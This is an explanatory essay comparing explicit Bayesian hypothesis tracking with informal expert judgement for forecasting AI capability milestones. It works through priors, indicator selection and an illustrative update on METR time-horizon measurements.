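# Forecasting AI progress: explicit Bayesian hypothesis tracking compared with informal expert judgement

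## The two methods and the claim to be tested

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do things they cannot yet do, such as finish several weeks of software engineering without help. AI policymakers, investors and AI lab managers use these estimates to plan. Many come from asking informed people what they expect. Others come from explicit models, in which a forecaster writes down assumptions and calculates what follows from them.

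The claim to be tested is that a written probabilistic model would have given earlier warning of recent AI advances than well-informed people did, without raising more false alarms. The condition about false alarms is needed because a forecaster who always predicts an advance soon would give early warning of every advance. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that most groups of forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred in the 18 months to October 2026. That does not show that a model would have given earlier warning, and no published study appears to have timed both methods against the same AI advances.

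Three terms recur. A milestone is a dated, checkable advance in AI capability that a forecast is about. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which testers use to compare AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in 2025 and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND. (Language models drafted most of that review's prose; the human team checked and revised it.)

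The choice of milestone limits how useful any warning can be. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that AI systems manage much shorter tasks in real work than their benchmark results suggest, and that the gap is widening. If he is right, an early and correct forecast of benchmark performance can still mislead anyone who reads it as a forecast of what AI can do in real work.

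### Written and unwritten reasoning

Informal expert judgement is forecasting without a written record of how the evidence led to the conclusion. For example, a researcher might read the month's papers, try the newest models, talk to colleagues and then put the chance of some milestone by the end of 2027 at 30%. The researcher may have excellent grounds for that estimate, but nobody else can see which papers affected it or by how much, and after a few months the researcher may not remember either.

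A hypothesis tracker is a written set of rival hypotheses with probabilities that the forecaster revises by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. One hypothesis might be that time horizons will keep growing exponentially. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes a rival. It splits progress into two technologies, the base language model and the "reasoning" that developers later trained into it, and attributes much of the recent growth to the arrival of reasoning. The resulting curve is qualitatively consistent with METR's data, but under this model exponential progress ends if new breakthroughs stop coming. Both hypotheses fit past data tolerably well, so the forecaster has to look for observations that they predict differently. Qualitative consistency is also not enough, because each hypothesis has to be specific enough to give a probability to next year's measurement.

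Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, similarly distinguished two kinds of forecast in a review whose figures date from about 2022. "Model-based" forecasts are the output of an explicit model, while "judgment-based" ones are not derived from an explicit model, though the forecasters may have consulted several. Both kinds come with medians and percentiles, so readers can't identify the method from the presence of a number. They differ in whether someone wrote down the steps, which in practice is a matter of degree.

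Polled probabilities are close to informal judgement, because a survey collects hundreds of numbers but almost none of the reasoning behind them. Sarma and colleagues give an example from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047 and the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. Some gap is reasonable, since full automation requires firms to adopt the technology as well as laboratories to build it. But we can't tell from the answers alone how much of the 69-year gap the respondents intended and how much came from the wording.

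Medians from superforecasters (generalist forecasters whom organisers select for a strong record in past tournaments) and from public forecasting platforms are a step closer to explicit hypothesis tracking. Participants often explain their forecasts in writing, and platform forecasts respond to news faster than annual surveys do. But even if forty forecasters each explain their own forecast, those explanations don't combine into one for the median. When the median moves, an observer has little besides the date from which to guess the cause.

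Trend extrapolation does make the expected path explicit, though usually for one hypothesis at a time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many benchmarks on a common scale, finds that the best models have gained about 0.55 units a year, and extends that trend three years ahead. It also reports that the same exercise in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed. The method is attractive because anyone can check such a result. However, a fitted line alone doesn't include a probability that the trend will change, so it provides no rule for how quickly to abandon the trend.

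Simulation models come closest to a tracker. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs one that simulates AI systems speeding up AI research and draws its uncertain parameters from probability distributions. In November 2026 METR estimated how much AI was accelerating work at the AI company Anthropic. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) applied a crude form of Bayes' rule, keeping the simulated histories that matched the estimate and discarding the rest. The same document also gives "all-things-considered" forecasts, which rest on the group members' judgement of several models together.

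Another model in Epoch's review, Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors", even resembles a tracker in form. It treats AI research as a series of trials that have all failed so far, and lets the forecaster spread probability over several updating rules and reweight them as more trials fail. But its only evidence is research inputs and the fact that the target has not been reached. A jump in a benchmark score would not change its forecast, although early warning would have to come from that kind of evidence.

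Forecasts by AI systems are a newer form that falls between the two methods. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Such a system counts as a tracker only if it keeps its hypotheses, and the weight it gives each one, from week to week where someone can inspect them, however well it scores.

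### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H in the light of evidence E as P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), where P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The term P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, is hard to estimate. Writing the rule once for each of two rival hypotheses and dividing one line by the other removes it:

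P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities after the evidence. The first bracket is the prior odds, the same ratio before the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. For each new observation, the forecaster estimates how much more probable it would be if progress were fast than if it were slow, and never has to re-estimate the overall probability of fast progress from scratch.

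This example uses invented numbers. In early 2025, a forecaster considers two hypotheses, that AI capabilities will stay on the faster trend they have followed since 2024, and that they will return to the older, slower one. She gives the fast trend 20% and the slow trend 80%, which is prior odds of 1 to 4. A new model then does well on a test, and she judges this result three times as probable under the fast trend as under the slow one. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives posterior odds of 3 to 4. The probability of the fast trend therefore rises from 20% to 3/7, or about 43%, though the slow trend is still more likely.

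To forecast a milestone, she multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of the milestone under that hypothesis, and adds the products. Todd's account of his own forecasts shows the same structure, but without recorded weights. He writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, and that his numbers were often halfway between the two trends. Equal weights would have given roughly the same numbers. By the end of 2025 he had corrected the mistake. Someone tracking the hypotheses explicitly would have recorded the weights at the start and had to decide at each new release whether to change them. It is unclear whether this would have led Todd to correct his forecasts sooner.

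### Why a tracker might be earlier

Several weak signals can together be strong evidence, and people may not combine them well. Suppose, again for illustration, that five observations each favour the fast trend by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. None would make anyone change a published forecast on its own. Together they give a ratio of about 7.6, which turns prior odds of 1 to 4 into about 1.9 to 1, a probability near 65%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the observations are independent under each hypothesis. If all five are versions of the same news, such as one model's scores on five similar benchmarks, the ratio of 1.5 should be counted only once, and the probability rises only to about 27%. A careless tracker who counts it five times can therefore shift towards the fast trend sooner than the evidence justifies.

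Writing down each update also exposes anchoring, the habit of staying too close to a starting figure. Someone with an informal forecast can respond to each surprise with little or no adjustment, leaving no record of how the surprises accumulate. To keep a forecast nearly unchanged in a tracker, the forecaster has to enter a likelihood ratio near 1 each time and defend it. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes many of the abrupt revisions that followed METR's November report as people "fixing their failure to update previously". The companies had been saying much the same about their internal pace for months. His other post on the subject, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), points to a document released with an Anthropic model six weeks earlier that already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Important signals are easier to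 identify in hindsight, and a company's statements about itself deserve a discount, but a tracker can record that discount in the likelihood ratio.

There is some evidence that people's overall views do not follow from their component beliefs. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters and domain experts debated long-range risks, some forecasts covered inputs to the Direct Approach, Epoch's model for estimating when advanced AI will arrive from trends in computing. *xpt forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the model gave earlier dates with the forecasters' inputs than the forecasters gave when asked for their overall view, even though some of their inputs were more cautious than Epoch's. For one growth rate, the superforecasters' range was 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, while Epoch's was 0.21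 to 0.65. The mismatch does not show who was right, because the forecasters may have had good reasons to distrust the model, but an explicit calculation makes the disagreement visible so that people can debate it.

Habit may have the same effect. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, suggests in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that people learn from short-term questions that things change more slowly than they think, and that this rule may fail over longer periods. Forecasters may not know where such an intuition came from, which makes it hard to notice when it has stopped working. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a survey of AI researchers, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) cited a long-running study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They hoped that AI researchers could do better by using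 the regular trends in their field, which is a reason to write those trends down.

### Why experts might be earlier

Some people have evidence that outsiders cannot include in a tracker. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and readers of the public version cannot retrace how they got from the data to the conclusion. In remarks quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said more generally that outsiders struggle to judge the rate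 of research because most of it happens inside the leading laboratories.

The AI Futures Project shows how limited access to information can affect an explicit model. Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their simulation had assigned a probability below 4% to a speed-up of that size by November 2026. Researchers with access to the laboratory's data could have revised their expectations weeks before the report reached the modellers. That advantage comes from access rather than from informal judgement, since an Anthropic employee could also keep an explicit tracker. A fair comparison therefore has to give both methods the same information, because otherwise it tests who had the better sources.

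Experts also draw on knowledge that they could share but that nobody has managed to put into a model. In Epoch's review, the weighted median arrival date for advanced AI was 2089 across the explicit models and 2045 across the judgement-based forecasts. Epoch inferred that people were using information or reasoning that the models left out. The comparison is loose, because Epoch used different formulas to average the two groups and the forecasts did not all define advanced AI the same way. Still, it is evidence against assuming that explicit models naturally give earlier dates than judgement does.

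The more serious difficulty is that Bayes' rule only moves probability among hypotheses already on the list. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, and one that nobody has thought of is in the same position. Sempere suspects that the true hypothesis is often missing in AI, and he cites the rise of large language models, which observers generally failed to predict. Adding "something else" to the list does not fix this by itself. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* argues that explicit updating needs explanations more specific than "I don't know", and a hypothesis that doesn't imply how likely the evidence is gives no likelihood ratio. An expert using informal judgement can start considering a new possibility as soon as they see an odd result.

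Sempere does not conclude that forecasters should give up on explicit methods. He gives the example of scenario planning, which may rely on an even stronger assumption that planners know the shape of events to come, and may offer no way to notice that all of the scenarios are poor. A tracker's record lets its keeper notice such a failure, because if every hypothesis on the list gave a low probability to what then happened, the list is probably wrong. Lifland and colleagues used their own result in this way. After the figure of less than 4%, they looked for the faults in their model, but by then the acceleration had already happened.

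## Choosing hypotheses, priors and indicators

Before any evidence arrives, a forecaster setting up a hypothesis tracker lists the hypotheses, gives each a starting probability (its prior), and picks indicators, which are observations that are more likely under some hypotheses than others. Bayes' rule takes these choices as given, so careful updating later can't make up for a poor one.

### Writing the hypotheses

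The hypotheses must be mutually exclusive so that the forecaster can divide 100% probability among them. "AI progress will be fast" and "reasoning models will keep improving" don't qualify, because both could be true. Defining the hypotheses by ranges of a measured quantity avoids the overlap. Suppose the milestone is a time horizon of one working month. The forecaster could then classify progress by how long time horizons take to double over the next two years, with under five months as "fast" and five months or more as "slow".

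These two hypotheses cover every doubling time, but they leave out some possible futures. Time horizons might stay flat for a year and then jump, in which case no doubling time would describe them well, or the tests might become so easy that they no longer measure time horizons. The list therefore also needs a "none of these" hypothesis with its own probability.

Good hypotheses also predict different observations before the milestone arrives. If time horizons double every four months, they will be only 1.25 times as long after three months as they would be with a doubling time of seven months, and 2.4 times as long after a year. A measurement that could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 would barely separate the two cases at three months but would separate them fairly well at a year. If the milestone may be only six months away, the forecaster needs another observation on which the hypotheses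 differ sooner. The hypothesis that a breakthrough will come in 2028 without any prior sign may be true, but nothing that happens before 2028 can raise its probability relative to a rival that predicts the same observations until then.

The remainder is hard to update because "none of these" does not imply any particular probability for the evidence. One workaround is to divide the possible results of the next measurement into five bands and give each a 20% probability under the remainder. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the priors are 30% for fast, 60% for slow and 10% for the remainder, and that the result falls in a band with a probability of 2% under fast and 1% under slow. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.6%, 0.6% and 2%, and rescaling these to sum to 100% puts the remainder at about 63%. If the result had instead fallen in a band with a probability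 of 40% under fast and 30% under slow, the remainder would have dropped to about 6%.

The 63% depends on where the forecaster drew the bands, so it is mainly useful as a prompt to look for a missing hypothesis. When she finds one, she should take its probability out of the remainder. She should not count the surprising result in its favour again, since that result already made the remainder grow. A hypothesis written to fit one odd measurement also needs to predict the next measurement before she puts much trust in it.

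### Imagining each hypothesis

Hypotheses that meet these conditions can still be hard to use. To estimate a likelihood ratio, the forecaster has to condition on each hypothesis, which means supposing that it is true and working out what else would then be likely. This is easier in textbook examples about medical tests, because doctors have seen many patients with and without a given disease and know how often the test comes back positive in each group. Forecasters have no such experience of a year in which AI systems did most AI research, and those who think such a year unlikely will have spent little time picturing it.

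As a rough check, the forecaster can try to describe a hypothesis, and what it implies about next year, in terms that its supporters would accept as their own view. If she can't, her likelihood ratio compares her own view with a caricature of theirs. By this argument, assigning probabilities is the easy part of keeping a tracker, and most of the benefit comes from having to think through each hypothesis in enough detail to assign them.

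Each hypothesis also contains unknowns that she has to average over. "Fast" includes a doubling time of three months and one of nearly five. If she thinks these equally likely, and gives an indicator an 80% probability in the first case and 40% in the second, its probability under "fast" is 60%. Someone who used the same hypotheses and indicator but weighted the two doubling times differently would get a different likelihood ratio. Recording only the final ratio would hide the source of that disagreement.

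### Setting priors

Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors model, introduced in the previous section, shows how a forecaster can derive a starting probability from very little information. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimated the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked how likely AGI should now seem to someone who had been in isolation since 1956, when the field of AI began, and had heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI research and that nobody had built AGI yet.

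The simplest answer uses Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year of research as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumes that before the first trial every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This is equivalent to starting with one virtual success and one virtual failure. After n real failures there have been n + 2 observations, one of them a success, so the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). By 2020 there had been 64 years without success, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the following year and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

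Davidson considered this far too high. The same rule implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, since the ten-year figure falls to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if it lasts a month. His framework keeps the structure of Laplace's rule and lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

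- the first-trial probability p, which is the chance of success on the first trial and reflects how hard the task seemed at the outset
- the number of virtual successes v, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate
- the start date, before which failure carries little information
- the definition of a trial, such as a calendar year or a given percentage increase in computing power

The formula for the next trial follows from counting observations. Let w be the number of virtual failures. The first-trial probability is the share of virtual observations that are successes, so p = v/(v + w), and therefore v + w = v/p. After n real failures there are v/p + n observations in total, of which v are still successes. The chance of success on the next trial is

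v / (v/p + n) = 1 / (1/p + n/v)

With few failures, 1/p makes up most of the denominator and the estimate stays near its starting value, but as failures accumulate, n/v becomes the larger term. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a hundred failures lower the estimate from a first-trial probability of 1/100 to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. More virtual successes represent more confidence in the starting value.

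Davidson's central value for p is 1/300, with v = 1 and a start date of 1956. As an illustration, 64 failed years then give 1/(300 + 64) = 1/364, or about 0.27%, for the next year. Each further failure adds one to the denominator, so the chance of sixteen more failures in a row is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

The probability of success at some point in those sixteen years is therefore 16/379, or 4.2%, which is consistent with Davidson's reported 4% by 2036.

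The result depends mostly on p, and there is little evidence for its value. Davidson estimated it from reference classes, which are groups of past cases similar enough to serve as a guide. One class consists of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field explicitly set out to build, and his 11 examples have a median completion time of 75 years. Others include inventions that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and favours a range for p from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a probability of AGI by 2036 of about 1% to 9%.

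Changing the definition of a trial has a similar effect. If a trial is a given percentage increase in the total research time spent on AI, the central estimate for 2036 doubles to 8%. If it is an increase in the computing power behind the largest AI systems, the estimate is 15%. Both inputs were growing quickly, so Davidson expected many more trials by 2036 than if each calendar year counted as one trial.

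Davidson gave each of the three definitions an initial weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible, then reweighted them all by how well each had predicted the failures so far. This gave an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, and he considered 1% to 18% plausible. The failures did not shift the weights much. In a simplified version with only the calendar-year rule (p = 1/300, v = 1) at 90% and impossibility at 10%, the rule gives an 82% chance of 64 failures in a row and impossibility gives 100%, so the weight on impossibility rises only from 10% to 12%. Davidson also concluded that anyone whose probability for 2036 is well below 5% must have begun by expecting AGI to take hundreds or thousands of years.

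### Why this model cannot warn early

The calendar-year version updates only on the fact that the milestone has not happened yet, which always lowers the forecast. With Davidson's central inputs, the probability of AGI within the following sixteen years was 5.1% in 1956 and 4.2% in 2020, and it will keep falling until someone builds AGI. The forecast therefore cannot serve as a warning, because it can never rise past a threshold.

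The probabilities in the versions based on research time and computing power can rise, because faster growth in spending adds more trials per year. But they depend only on effort, not on what AI systems can do. Davidson says one weakness of his framework is that it leaves out evidence about how close AGI is. He also thought its near-term probabilities were too high, because the best systems of 2021 were plainly far from AGI.

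Davidson offered the result as a prior for others to update. A forecaster tracking hypotheses can start from his figure and update it using indicators that respond to capability. She should not count the failure to build AGI before 2020 as new evidence, because the prior already includes it.

Virtual observations are also useful for smaller questions with few precedents. A forecaster who wants a prior for "fast" might find three earlier accelerations in comparable technologies, two of which lasted more than a year. The raw share is 67%. Laplace's rule adds one virtual success and one virtual failure, which gives 3/5, or 60%. With only three cases, which technologies count as comparable probably matters more than the correction.

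### Choosing indicators

To keep the arithmetic short, this example leaves out the remainder and uses only the two hypotheses, with a prior of 30% for "fast" and 70% for "slow". The forecaster's indicator is an AI system passing a certain software test by June, which she expects with 60% probability under "fast" and 20% under "slow". The overall chance of seeing it is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 32%. If it appears, the probability of "fast" rises to 0.18/0.32, or 56%. If June passes without it, the probability of "fast" falls to 0.12/0.68, or 18%.

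Without a deadline, the forecaster could never record the indicator as absent, so the tracker would only ever include evidence for "fast". The two possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, must also average to the prior. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores AI models on their ability to think up informative intermediate questions, writes this condition as p = q·p⁽¹⁾ + (1 − q)·p⁽⁰⁾, where p is the current probability, q is the chance of a yes, and p⁽¹⁾ and p⁽⁰⁾ are the probabilities after a yes and after a no. In the example, 32% of 56% plus 68% of 18% gives about 30%. If a forecaster expects to become more confident in a hypothesis whichever way the indicator turns out, she has made a mistake that she can find before any evidence arrives.

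To compare indicators she needs a measure of how much each one is likely to teach her. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, use the expected value of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If U is the outcome of interest and c the indicator, the value of information is

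VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U | not c) ‖ P(U))

When the probability of a yes-or-no outcome moves from b to a, the divergence is KL(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). An indicator's VOI can be at most the value of learning U itself, which is the entropy of U, −b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b). Dividing the VOI by that maximum gives the share of the uncertainty about U that the forecaster expects the indicator to remove.

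On average, the software test removes about 12% of the forecaster's uncertainty. A more dramatic event makes a poor indicator if it probably won't happen under any hypothesis. For example, an event with a probability of 5% under "fast" and 0.1% under "slow" has a likelihood ratio of 50, and seeing it would raise "fast" from 30% to about 96%. But the forecaster has less than a 2% chance of seeing it, and its absence would barely change her view. On average, this indicator removes only 2.6% of her uncertainty, about a fifth as much as the software test.

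### Asking experts for indicators

McCaslin and colleagues tested whether structured interviews produce better indicators than forecasting platforms do. They studied human extinction caused by AI before 2100, which is not a capability milestone, so the result applies to AI progress only by analogy. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Every interviewee gave a probability of extinction and then described events, typically by 2030, 2050 and 2070, that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a great deal. Each interview produced a conditional tree, a diagram that links each event to the probability of extinction if that event happens.

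Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events rather than duller, more likely ones. A separate team then turned their ideas into 75 precisely worded questions, sometimes loosening the thresholds to make a yes more likely. The team considered how well each wording captured the original idea, whether anyone could settle the answer in practice, and how the question might resolve yes or no for the wrong reason. One question asks whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, will double every two years before 2030. Another concerns AI systems that shut large numbers of people out of voting, bank accounts or the internet, with a numerical threshold for each.

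Eight superforecasters screened the questions at about a minute each, then spent around twenty minutes on each question in a shorter list. They also rated popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

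| Question | Origin | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, banking or the internet by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years before 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| An AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test before 2030 | Platforms | 0.27% |
| An AI can read and understand novels, by 2030 | Platforms | 0.05% |

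The design of the comparison somewhat favours the interviews. People on forecasting platforms mostly choose questions that interest them for their own sake, and McCaslin and colleagues say it is unsurprising that a deliberate search for informative questions did better. Even so, the average interview question for 2030 removed only 1.2% of the uncertainty, so a forecaster would need many fairly independent questions to reduce it much.

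With eight raters, one person can determine a ranking. The question about shutting people out came first for 2030 because one superforecaster thought the event had a 0.5% chance but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The question removed 25% of the uncertainty for that rater and about 0.5% on average for the other seven. Without this answer, the interview questions for 2030 would remove roughly 0.8% on average, still well above the platform questions' 0.1%. The interview questions' advantage as a group is therefore more credible than their individual rankings. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two questions differed significantly.

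The ratings were also unstable for the near-term questions that matter most for early warning. The same people rated the value of information of the 2030 questions in the quick screening and again in the longer survey two months later, and there was almost no correlation between the two sets of ratings (0.03). Every rater gave the question about deep learning revenue a value of zero in the screening, but it came second in the longer survey. Events between the rounds, changes in wording or more time to think may explain some of the difference. Ratings of the questions for 2050 to 2070 were much more consistent, with a correlation of at least 0.9 between the two rounds for five of the eight raters.

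The survey also showed how hard it is to condition on a hypothesis. At first the superforecasters often gave incoherent answers, which implied that extinction and the indicator event together were more likely than extinction alone. The researchers checked for this and asked them to revise. In a separate sample of 11 experts who were more worried about AI, each rating a handful of questions, the most informative question was whether no AGI would have passed tests of alignment (roughly, of doing what its developers intend) by 2070. On average, that outcome multiplied the experts' estimate of the risk by 1.5 and the superforecasters' by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have pictured a world with no AGI at all, although the wording also covers a world with only unaligned AGI. An observation's value as an indicator therefore depends on which hypotheses the forecaster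 holds and what she thinks each one implies.

Indicators can also overlap, so a forecaster should choose them as a set. To measure the combined effect of four of the best questions, the researchers asked seven superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of yes and no answers. If all four events happened, the group's estimate of the risk would rise to 10.7 times its current level, and if none did, it would fall to 0.3 times that level. This method does not assume that the indicators are independent, but each added indicator doubles the number of combinations, so ten indicators would require 1,024 answers from each person.

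All of these values come from forecasters' expectations about how they would change their minds. *CruxBench* can measure actual changes because it uses forecasts recorded on a platform before and after an intermediate question resolves. However, the data cover only the answer that occurred, and other news in the meantime can also move the forecast. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a similar check on their own results. Once their questions begin to resolve in 2030, researchers could ask the same people for new forecasts and compare the changes with the ones they had predicted.

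## Updating on evidence, with a worked example

The following illustrative tracker uses METR's real measurements of 50% time horizons from April 2025 to February 2026. Nobody kept this tracker at the time, and the prior, the growth rates and the size of the error are assumptions.

### The measurements

METR gives AI systems about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to attempt most of the same tasks and records how long they take. Then it fits a curve for each AI system, in which the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

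1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length t at which the chance of success is one half, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger task suite and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). On the new suite, the time horizon was 121 minutes for OpenAI's o3, 214 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 320 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

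On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty term had made every curve slightly too shallow, which tended to raise the horizons of the strongest systems. According to METR (2026), the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 has a corrected horizon of 719 minutes, or just under 12 hours. The figures for the other three models predate the correction, so they are not directly comparable with the Opus 4.6 figure. If the correction also lowered o3's figure, growth since o3 was somewhat faster than the calculation below implies.

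Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI systems than tasks taking about 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This tracker starts at two hours, above that range, but one that started with GPT-4 would need to be adjusted for this difference.

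### Three updates

The forecaster's "slow" hypothesis is that the longest time horizon doubles every 207 days, and her "fast" hypothesis is that it doubles every 122 days. She gives slow a 70% probability and fast 30%, and measures growth from o3's release on 16 April 2025. She expects readings to be normally distributed around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, so about two-thirds of them should be within a factor of 1.4 of it.

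If x is the observed number of doublings since o3, and m is the number that a hypothesis predicts, the likelihood ratio of fast to slow is

exp{ [(x − m_slow)² − (x − m_fast)²] / (2 × 0.5²) }

GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3, and its horizon was log₂(214/121) = 0.82 doublings longer. The slow hypothesis predicted 113/207 = 0.55 doublings and the fast one predicted 113/122 = 0.93. Before rounding, slow missed by 0.277 and fast by 0.104, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.14 in favour of fast. This moves the odds on fast from 30:70 to about 34:70, raising its probability from 30% to 33%. The other two readings work the same way.

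| Model | Days after o3 | Horizon (minutes) | Doublings since o3 | Slow predicts | Fast predicts | Ratio, fast to slow | Probability of fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0 | 121 | 0 | | | | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 113 | 214 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 222 | 320 | 1.40 | 1.07 | 1.82 | 0.88 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 295 | 719 | 2.57 | 1.43 | 2.42 | 13.2 | 85% |

After seven months and two new models, the forecaster's probabilities are back where they started. Opus 4.5 counts slightly against the fast hypothesis. Its horizon was longer than the slow hypothesis predicted, but still closer to that prediction than to the fast one. Almost all of the change comes from Opus 4.6.

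Someone keeping the tracker at the time would have seen different numbers. Until the end of January 2026 she would have had only the old suite, which put o3 at 94 minutes, GPT-5 at 138 and Opus 4.5 at 289. Those figures give ratios of 0.76 and 1.68, so her probability for fast would have fallen to 25% and then risen to 35%. She would also have had to wait for Opus 4.6, since the update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that METR added it on 20 February, 15 days after the date in the table. If the later correction cut that reading by a full 20%, her probability would have risen to about 95% and come back down in March.

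Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, updated informally on the same model. In January 2026 her median for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) raised it to over 100 hours. The 12-hour figure had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so she did not take it literally. She gave more weight to Opus 4.6's ability to solve, at least sometimes, 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and to examples of AI agents building large programs such as a C compiler. Extended to the end of 2026, the tracker's two hypotheses predict about 16 and 70 hours. Her old median was between these predictions, but her new one is above both, so she could not have reached it by reweighting the hypotheses.

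### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

The final 85% is fragile. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Change | Final probability of fast |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Error of 0.3 doublings | 99.8% |
| Error of 1 doubling | 45% |
| Error of 0.9 doublings for Opus 4.6 only | 49% |
| Opus 4.6 at 9 hours (no failures on short tasks) | 52% |
| Opus 4.6 at 7 h 38 min (adjusted for noisy task lengths) | 30% |
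| Opus 4.6 at 7 h 11 min (private tasks only) | 23% |
| Fast doubles every 89 days | 15% |

METR's confidence intervals suggest an error of roughly 0.5 doublings for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, and about 0.9 for Opus 4.6. These figures probably overstate the error in comparisons between models. The intervals mostly reflect which tasks METR happened to include, and since all of the models face largely the same tasks, some of the error cancels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation.

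The alternative values for Opus 4.6 come from METR's own checks. Removing the publicly available tasks cut its horizon by 40%, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. A few public tasks in which the AI optimises machine-learning code account for nearly all the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. In a January note, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors warned that many people overstate the measurements' precision (METR, 2026).

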